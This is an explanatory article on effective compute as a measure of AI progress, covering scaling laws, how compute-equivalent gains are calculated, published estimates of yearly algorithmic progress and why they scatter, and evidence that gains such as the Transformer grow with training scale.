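# Effective compute as a single measure of AI progress

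## What is effective compute, and how is the multiplier calculated?

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that combines the amount of computation used to train a model with how efficiently the training method turned that computation into performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, using a method that needs a quarter of the computation an older method needs for the same result. The model's effective compute is then 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Forecasters use the measure to project how capable future systems will be, and some AI companies have used it in their safety policies to decide when a new model needs fresh tests.

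The efficiency multiplier is harder to measure than the number of operations, which a developer can count from its own records. Measuring efficiency requires comparing two methods, and the result can depend on the size of the models and the test used.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling curve

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to estimate it for the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about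 four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average error on held-out text, which the developer kept out of the training data. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would score 2.3, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The measure is old but still in use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed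 it as a common measure for AI developers and published figures from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe these figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

Loss falls as training compute rises, and it falls with surprising regularity. Kaplan and colleagues found that it followed power laws, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the basic form as

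L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below with any amount of compute, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it drops. Subtracting the floor and plotting the rest on logarithmic axes gives close to a straight line with slope −α, called the scaling curve. The exponent is small. Kaplan and colleagues put it near 0.05 for compute, in a fit without a floor, so doubling the compute reduced the loss by only about 3%. The formula describes the range of sizes that people have tried, and its slope can differ between experimental settings.

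### The compute-equivalent gain

A better training method puts a second curve below the first. Effective compute is based on the horizontal gap between the curves, which is the compute saved in reaching the same loss, rather than the vertical gap, which is the drop in loss for the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

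If a new method is f times as efficient as an old one, it does as well with compute C as the old one does with f times C. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore defines effective compute in its newsletter as the efficiency gain times the training compute. The old method is the reference algorithm, and effective compute is always a count of its operations. A figure for effective compute is incomplete without a reference algorithm, just as a real wage is incomplete without a base year.

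Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation as a recipe:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the improvement added, at the same compute, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the second score.
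4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step involves guesswork, because usually nobody has trained the old kind of model at exactly C′. The analyst either extends the old scaling curve or uses a bound. Davidson and colleagues often had to use a bound. When an improved model beat a larger unimproved one, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as the minimum gain.

Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much less the new method would need to match the old one. Both definitions give the same answer if f is constant. If f varies, they evaluate it at different points, C′ and C, and give different numbers for the same improvement.

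The product form is now standard in economic models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute only through their product. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore raises capability exactly as much as 1% more compute, so an estimate of the return on compute is also an estimate of the return on algorithms.

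### An example from start to finish

In this invented example, the old method follows L = 1.9 + 100 × C^(−0.1) and the new one follows L = 1.9 + 87 × C^(−0.1), where L is loss and C is compute. The floor (1.9) and the exponent are the same for both, so at any given compute the new method reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 13%. The curves resemble the ones that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, which had a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093.

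| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.90 | 2.77 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²¹ | 2.69 | 2.59 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² | 2.53 | 2.45 | 4 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | 2.40 | 2.34 | 4 × 10²³ |

In the row for 10²² FLOP, the new method reaches a loss of 2.45, which is 0.55 above the floor. The old method reaches that loss when 100 × C^(−0.1) = 0.55, so it needs about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Because the slopes are equal, the same calculation works in every row and simplifies to f = (100/87)^(1/0.1) = (100/87)¹⁰ ≈ 4.0. A 13% lower coefficient becomes a factor of four in compute because, with an exponent of 0.1, small reductions in loss require large increases in compute. The vertical gap narrows from 0.13 at the top of the table to about 0.06 at the bottom, while the horizontal gap stays constant, which makes it attractive as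 a measure.

Now suppose a developer trained its last model by the old method with 10²¹ FLOP, and trains the next one by the new method with 10²² FLOP. The hardware factor is 10, whether the extra operations come from more chips, faster chips or a longer run. The algorithmic factor is 4.

The remaining factor is post-training, which follows pretraining and teaches the model skills such as carrying out instructions. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training because it is measured beforehand, so the developer uses a mathematics test instead. The new model scores 50% with last year's post-training and 56% with this year's. If earlier models needed three times the training compute to go from 50% to 56%, the post-training factor is 3.

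The product is 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. The new model has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²¹ for the last model. Forecasters often work in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), where they add the exponents instead of multiplying the factors. Here that gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 orders of magnitude.

The 120 implies that the new model performs as well as an old-style model would with 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. No such old-style model exists, so nobody can check this directly. The calculation also multiplies factors measured on two different tasks, since the 4 came from predicting text and the 3 from a mathematics test.

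### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers had long measured algorithmic progress as saved computation in chess programs and software that solves planning problems before Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the idea to deep learning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network whose results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its first five guesses 79.1% of the time. They calculated the computation used to train each network by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data.

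The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations per pass. The required compute therefore halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have cut the cost only 11-fold.

Hernandez and Brown then gave effective compute its present meaning by multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in compute. An earlier analysis from OpenAI, where both worked, had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency had improved 25-fold by 2018, so they estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. Their comparison was with 2012 models scaled up to present performance with more compute, more parameters,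 more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that."

They called this part of the work more speculative than the rest, with reason. The factor of 25 came from image classifiers they had trained only to a 2012 standard. They applied it to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger than those of 2012, and the large systems they had in mind played Go and video games or processed language. They guessed that 25 was too low, partly because machine translation had improved 61-fold in three years, and partly because the method leaves out whatever it took to reach a new ability for the first time. The 44 was also slightly uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

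*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a larger weakness in Hernandez and Brown's measurement, which is that the pace of progress could change by a factor of about ten depending on the target accuracy. If the target is low, old networks can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem unimportant. Algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress when the target is high, because an old network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

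To avoid choosing an arbitrary performance target, they extended an existing dataset of 124 vision models and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy on ImageNet depends on compute, the amount of data and the calendar year. The year stands in for the quality of the algorithms, so comparing its effect with that of extra compute shows how much compute a year of research is worth. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. This estimate is imprecise, since algorithms would improve eightfold a year at the short end of that interval and by about 40% at the long end.

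Two years later, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a formula in which the loss depends separately on the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow by a constant percentage each year. Since training compute is about 6ND, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. Their estimate leaves out post-training improvements, which Davidson and colleagues tried to measure in the same unit with their work on compute-equivalent gains.

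### Why use one number, and when is it enough?

The first advantage of effective compute is that it expresses different kinds of progress in a common unit. AI benchmarks report accuracy, game ratings, translation scores and loss, and there is no obvious way to tell whether a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is a bigger advance than a 10% drop in perplexity. Davidson and colleagues therefore call the compute-equivalent gain a "common currency". In its summary of the 2020 work, OpenAI compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

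A common unit also makes progress easier to extrapolate. Benchmarks stop being useful once systems approach the maximum score, and this can happen quickly. Hernandez and Brown noted that systems took 15 years to reach human level on an early test of handwritten digits, but only nine months on a language test from 2018. Compute has no such limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year. If software contributed another factor of three (a round figure for illustration), effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and a forecaster could extend that trend into future years.

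Effective compute is most useful for safety planning because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, when no benchmark scores are available. The developer calculates training compute from the model's planned size and the amount of training text, and gets a first estimate of f from small trial runs. A company can then predict that its next run will have, for example, eight times the effective compute of its last one, and plan its testing around that.

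All of this works only under certain conditions, and the questions that follow test them. To begin with, f has to be the same at every scale. In terms of the curves, the two lines must be parallel, an assumption that Epoch AI makes explicit and calls a simplification. If the new method has a different exponent, α′, and a different height, A′, the algebra of the example gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

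The compute C drops out of the multiplier only if the exponents are equal. With an old exponent of 0.10 and a new one of 0.11, a gain of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP becomes a gain of about 11 at 10²³, even though the algorithms are the same. When the exponents differ, the growth rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the reference, whereas with equal exponents, changing the reference only multiplies every figure by the same constant.

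The gain must also be the same on every task. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because many improvements are narrow, such as learning to use a calculator, while more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. If a new method had a gain of 20 in arithmetic and 2 in translation, an old-style model with twice the compute would be worse at arithmetic than the new model, and one with 20 times the compute would be better at translation. No old-style model would match the new one, so no single amount of compute would be equivalent to it. An average of the two gains would depend on how much weight the analyst gave to arithmetic. The same problem arises if pretraining loss and task scores give different gains for one method.

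Finally, the calculation only works if separate gains multiply. The 120 in the example assumes that the post-training factor of 3 is as large with the new pretraining method as with the old one. If both improve some of the same skills, the combined gain is smaller. Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency gains combine in ways that are hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring the gain from each of several changes that separate a modern Transformer from an LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from making all the changes at once was 7.9, so multiplying would have overstated the total almost threefold.

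## How fast does the index say AI software is improving?

Most estimates of software progress fall between threefold and twentyfold a year, so matching last year's model takes between a third and a twentieth of the training compute. Much of the literature calls this algorithmic progress, but it includes every improvement other than more physical compute, such as better data. The estimates come from records of published models, not experiments, and their error margins are wide enough that a true rate of twofold or thirtyfold is hard to rule out.

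### Two ways to estimate the rate

The direct method is to choose a level of performance, then find the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models on a logarithmic scale gives the yearly saving in compute. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months. For DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, it halved every 6.9 months, and for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, every 14.9 months. The estimated pace therefore varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on which model they chose to match, and each estimate relied on the few later models whose training compute they knew.

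The statistical method, which Erdil and Besiroglu had used on image classifiers, fits one equation for performance, compute and date to all the models at once. It can include models whose scores match no other model's, but its accuracy depends on the choice of equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Software progress is likewise measured as the improvement that compute does not explain, so any error about the effect of compute also distorts the estimate of software progress.

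### The founding estimate

Ho and colleagues used the statistical method for their main result, which is the starting point for most later work. They collected some 400 language models with published scores on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For 231 of them, they had the loss, publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens that the equation requires. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of these.

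They started from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E is its floor. The middle term is the error that comes from having a limited number of parameters (N), and the last term is the error from having limited training data (D). Effective parameters and effective data then take the place of N and D:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

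Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. A billion parameters in 2020 therefore count for more than a billion did in 2012.

The fit estimates how fast each error term shrinks with size and with each passing year. Dividing the yearly rate by the exponent for size converts a year of research into an equivalent increase in size. For data, the fitted values were 0.036 a year and an exponent of 0.040, so g_D is 0.90. For parameters, they were 0.004 and 0.068, so g_N is about 0.06. These add up to 0.96, which implies that effective compute grew by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, a year at constant physical compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. The published median, which comes from refitting the equation to resampled data, is 8.4 months.

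Nearly all of the growth in this calculation comes from the data term, but that split is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant, and refits that raise one tend to lower the other, though their combined effect is steadier. The equation also cannot separate better training text from better use of the same text.

Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted loss about as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from their data whether the gain is the same at every scale.

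The published confidence intervals differ because they include different amounts of this uncertainty. The preferred equation gives 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best equations gives 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The abstract rounds these to 8 months and about 5 to 14. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold yearly gain. The preferred equation's interval corresponds to yearly gains from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and the pooled interval to gains from 1.6-fold to 256-fold. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, gave another interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He had recalculated the interval with updated data but kept the same central estimate.

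From 2014 to 2023, the saving compounds to about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for six of those ten orders of magnitude. In a separate calculation based on each factor's average contribution to the fall in loss, algorithms accounted for 5–40% of the improvement, and larger models and datasets accounted for the rest.

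Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving; the figure is an extrapolation, which Ho and colleagues call naive. They point out that their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold, because early researchers did not train their networks with enough compute for such a comparison. Gundlach and colleagues later attributed most of the progress since 2017, also by extrapolation, to two changes whose benefit grows with scale.

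### Estimates from benchmarks

The newer estimates measure performance on tasks instead of loss, so they can pick up some of the gains from post-training.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with slope k, and that better software lifts the whole line. To separate k from the effect of better software, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Software raised the score of frontier models by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

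Because the slope k is the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it has a large effect. If software adds 0.3 a year, Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies a 4.5-fold saving, and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a 12-fold one. Each slope comes from just four models. Re-estimating the yearly gain for each slope gave a fourfold saving for Llama 2 and a twentyfold saving for Llama 3.1.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, extended the direct method by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each of a dozen score thresholds, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each line gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

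The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest, for a score of 45, began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with roughly a tenth of the compute. Without that threshold, Scher's weighted average would be about 25-fold instead of 57-fold. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used a lot of compute for their ability, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is less sensitive to which models are included. His overall judgement, which also draws on earlier studies, was 20-fold.

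In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured performance by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated from two model families that the horizon grows with compute to the power of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times as long. The rate of software progress is then the horizon's growth rate divided by 0.45, minus the growth rate of compute.

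In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing that by 0.45 gives about 2.6. If compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.6, which leaves 1.2 for software, or a little over threefold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold growth from a fuller dataset.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Interval |
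|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on test texts | 3× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× across Llama generations |
| The same, regression on compute and date | Combined benchmark score | 20× | 7–40× |
| The same, direct method | Combined benchmark score | 10× | 2–400× (full range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
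| Scher, overall judgement | Average of ten benchmarks | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | Capability in general | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Intervals are 95% unless the table gives another description.

The last row is the best guess from Anson Ho's essay, and it covers all training compute, including post-training. He reached it by weighing the other estimates and a few case studies, and warned that it could easily change. One of the case studies gives a lower figure, a gain of two- to fivefold a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

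Later publications mostly reuse these figures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer yearly rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (late October 2026), Tadepalli took the rate from existing studies and noted that their estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

### Why the estimates scatter

Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so analysts must either estimate it or leave the model out, and either choice can change the result. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because a couple of compute figures in the database were wrong. The direct method is especially sensitive to such errors because it picks out the models that seem to have used the least compute. The analysis also left out OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used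 less compute. With a reliable figure for o1, the steepest of Scher's lines might have started lower.

After these exclusions, few models remain at each level of performance. Each of Scher's thresholds with a measurable slope had between two and eight record-setting models, and the line for a score of 50 was based on two models released five weeks apart. Gaps this short can produce absurd yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

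Benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two, so a long series has to join several tests together. Newer tests may favour newer models. Scher's index, for example, gives weight to using software tools, which hardly any developers were training models to do two years earlier. Some developers also tune models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is outside those tests. Loss measurements have a similar problem. In one copy of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59.

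Finally, compute and software have improved together, so it is hard to separate their effects on scores. Ho and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters by estimating k from all their models at once instead of within Llama generations. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so this method counted some of the gains from design as gains from compute. The estimate of k rose to 0.22, and the estimate of software progress at the frontier fell from sixfold to 2.7-fold a year.

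### What if some developers have better methods?

The 2024 equation assigns the same software quality to every model published at the same time, whether it came from a leading company or a university group. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can bias the result, because developers use small experiments to learn how good their methods are and then decide how much compute and data to use.

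The bias could go either way. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation includes only the data, so it overstates the value of data and understates software progress. If instead developers with excellent methods can beat their rivals with modest datasets and so don't pay for larger ones, large datasets go with weaker methods and seem to help less than they do. The equation then attributes too much of the models' improvement to software progress.

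Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true gain of about 1.6-fold a year. A correlation of 0.5 between quality of methods and amount of data made the gain look like 1.2-fold, and a correlation of −0.5 made it look like 2.5-fold. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he cautioned against taking them too seriously.

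He also found a hint that the real bias is upward. Experiments that hold the training method fixed put the exponent for data near 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. The formula for the yearly growth rate divides by this exponent, so using the higher value cuts the rate by a factor of about nine. Because that factor applies to the continuous growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.1-fold. The halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the total gain since 2014 would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

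A correction that large is hard to believe. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold reduction in compute for machine translation took only three years, and the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every six months. Both figures compare actual training runs and do not depend on the disputed exponent. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the mismatch, but attributed it to the range of their data. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over much of that range the curves with the two exponents have similar slopes, so the data barely distinguish them. Whitfill called the factor of nine a first pass.

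The objection still weakens the published intervals, which were calculated on the assumption that developers' methods are equally good. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the intervals without removing the bias. Whitfill proposes running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

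### One noisy quantity or several?

Estimates as far apart as threefold and 16-fold could come from studies that measured the same thing. Ho and colleagues (2025) got central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold from a single collection of models just by changing the method. The size of the estimates also does not correspond to what each study included. Whitfill and colleagues' benchmark-based figure captures some post-training but is hardly higher than the 2024 figure, which captures none.

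However, the definitions differ, and more data would not change that. Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done, while frontier progress is the rise in the best achievable performance due to better software. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on an existing model's outputs and know in advance that the goal is reachable. Its speed also depends on how efficient the first developer was. The tenfold drop in the week after Grok 3 reflects how much compute xAI had used, and the commenter on Scher's post suggested separate figures for catching up with efficient and inefficient developers.

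Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 result, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a figure of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure measures how fast the cost of running models is falling, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this figure does little to confirm the 2024 result.

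Published ranges often mix these quantities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to 60-fold. The top of the wider range matches Scher's weighted catch-up figure, and the bottom matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining. The catch-up rate is relevant to judging how soon more groups could train a model as dangerous as an existing one. The 2024 estimate is probably too low for this purpose because it leaves out post-training. Forecasting the best models requires the frontier rate, which Scher's 60-fold figure does not estimate.

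## Does an algorithm save the same share of compute at every scale?

Most estimates of yearly progress assume that the efficiency gain depends on the date but not on the size of the training run. In their 2025 benchmark study, for example, Ho and colleagues assumed that better software raises the whole line relating capability to compute without changing its slope, and they left testing this to future work. Later experiments suggest that the assumption roughly holds for many small refinements but fails badly for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. If so, part of the apparent progress from a steady stream of new algorithms is actually the growing benefit of one old invention as training runs get larger.

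### When two scaling curves have different slopes

Suppose the old method's loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) and the new method's is b × C^(−β). The gain f is the number for which the new method with compute C/f matches the old method with compute C:

a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

The right-hand side equals b × C^(−β) × f^β, so f^β = (a/b) × C^(β−α), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

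The gain is constant only if the two curves have equal exponents. If the new curve is steeper, each tenfold increase in the old algorithm's compute multiplies the gain by 10^(1 − α/β), where α is the old curve's exponent and β is the new curve's.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to small LSTMs (a = 39.7, α = 0.067) and small 2017-style Transformers (b = 74.9, β = 0.089). With these values, the gain is roughly 0.0008 × C^0.25, which rises by about 77% with every tenfold increase in compute.

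C in this formula is the LSTM's compute. Davidson and colleagues' definition starts from the new method's compute instead, which changes the formula to (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1). The result then more than doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

| Compute C (FLOP) | Gain if C is the LSTM's compute | Gain if C is the Transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 22 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 70 | 280 |
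| 10²² | 220 | 1,300 |

Both columns describe the same pair of curves. A Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵, so one column lists the gain of 1,300 at 10²² FLOP and the other lists it at 1.3 × 10²⁵. The columns differ by a factor of six in the bottom row. Gundlach and colleagues report totals that correspond to the last column, although their formal definition matches the middle one.

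### Many small gains and one large one

They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component of a system to measure its contribution. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalization step from after each block of the network to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Replacing the simpler SGD with AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

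These gains do not multiply. Making all the changes that separate a modern Transformer from an LSTM gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, but the product of the separate gains is 21.7. The four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gave a 1.33-fold gain together, but the product of their separate gains is 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, however. The 7.9-fold and 1.33-fold figures come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7-fold for the four changes, which is much closer to 3.55, and 5.9-fold for all the changes from the LSTM.

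They trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers on web text to see how the gains change with size. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Modern Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to come within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times less to come within 2.5. The ratio therefore grew nearly fourfold within the range they tested.

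The two kinds of Transformer had almost the same slope, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible and the changes since 2017 as scale-invariant. But with the published fits, the modern design's advantage over the 2017 one grows from about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2-fold at 10²² FLOP.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla: a growing gain from the same network

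A developer with a fixed compute budget must divide it between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Researchers later traced the difference to flaws in the earlier experiments, which used small models and didn't count some of the parameters.

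Gundlach and colleagues calculated what this correction was worth. They took DeepMind's formula for loss as the truth, worked out the loss that a developer following the Kaplan rule would get, and asked how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need for the same loss. Their equations give these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
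| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules recommend nearly the same model, so switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla saves nothing. At larger budgets, the Kaplan rule recommends models that are far too large for the text they are trained on, and it wastes a growing share of compute. The saving depends on scale even though the network and the law relating its loss to parameters and data are the same under both rules. This is because loss under the Kaplan rule is a sum of two power laws that shrink at different rates, so on logarithmic axes it curves away from the straight Chinchilla line.

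The calculation gives the historical gain only if developers really followed the Kaplan rule before 2022. For many models nobody outside the developer knows.

### How the gains reach 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by the Kaplan rule gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold. The changes they treat as scale-invariant together give 2.6-fold, including a factor of 2 from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, they compare contributions by logarithm, which attributes 72% of the total to the Transformer and 88% to the two scale-dependent changes together.

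The same inventions improve efficiency far less in small training runs. At the scale of the ablations, the measured gain is 7.9-fold. Including generous estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to 76-fold. The researchers estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

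The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. Data selection, many minor inventions, or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) used the first version's figures to separate the effect of the inventions from the effect of growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold rise comes from the Transformer, so the rise measured from after its invention would be much smaller still.

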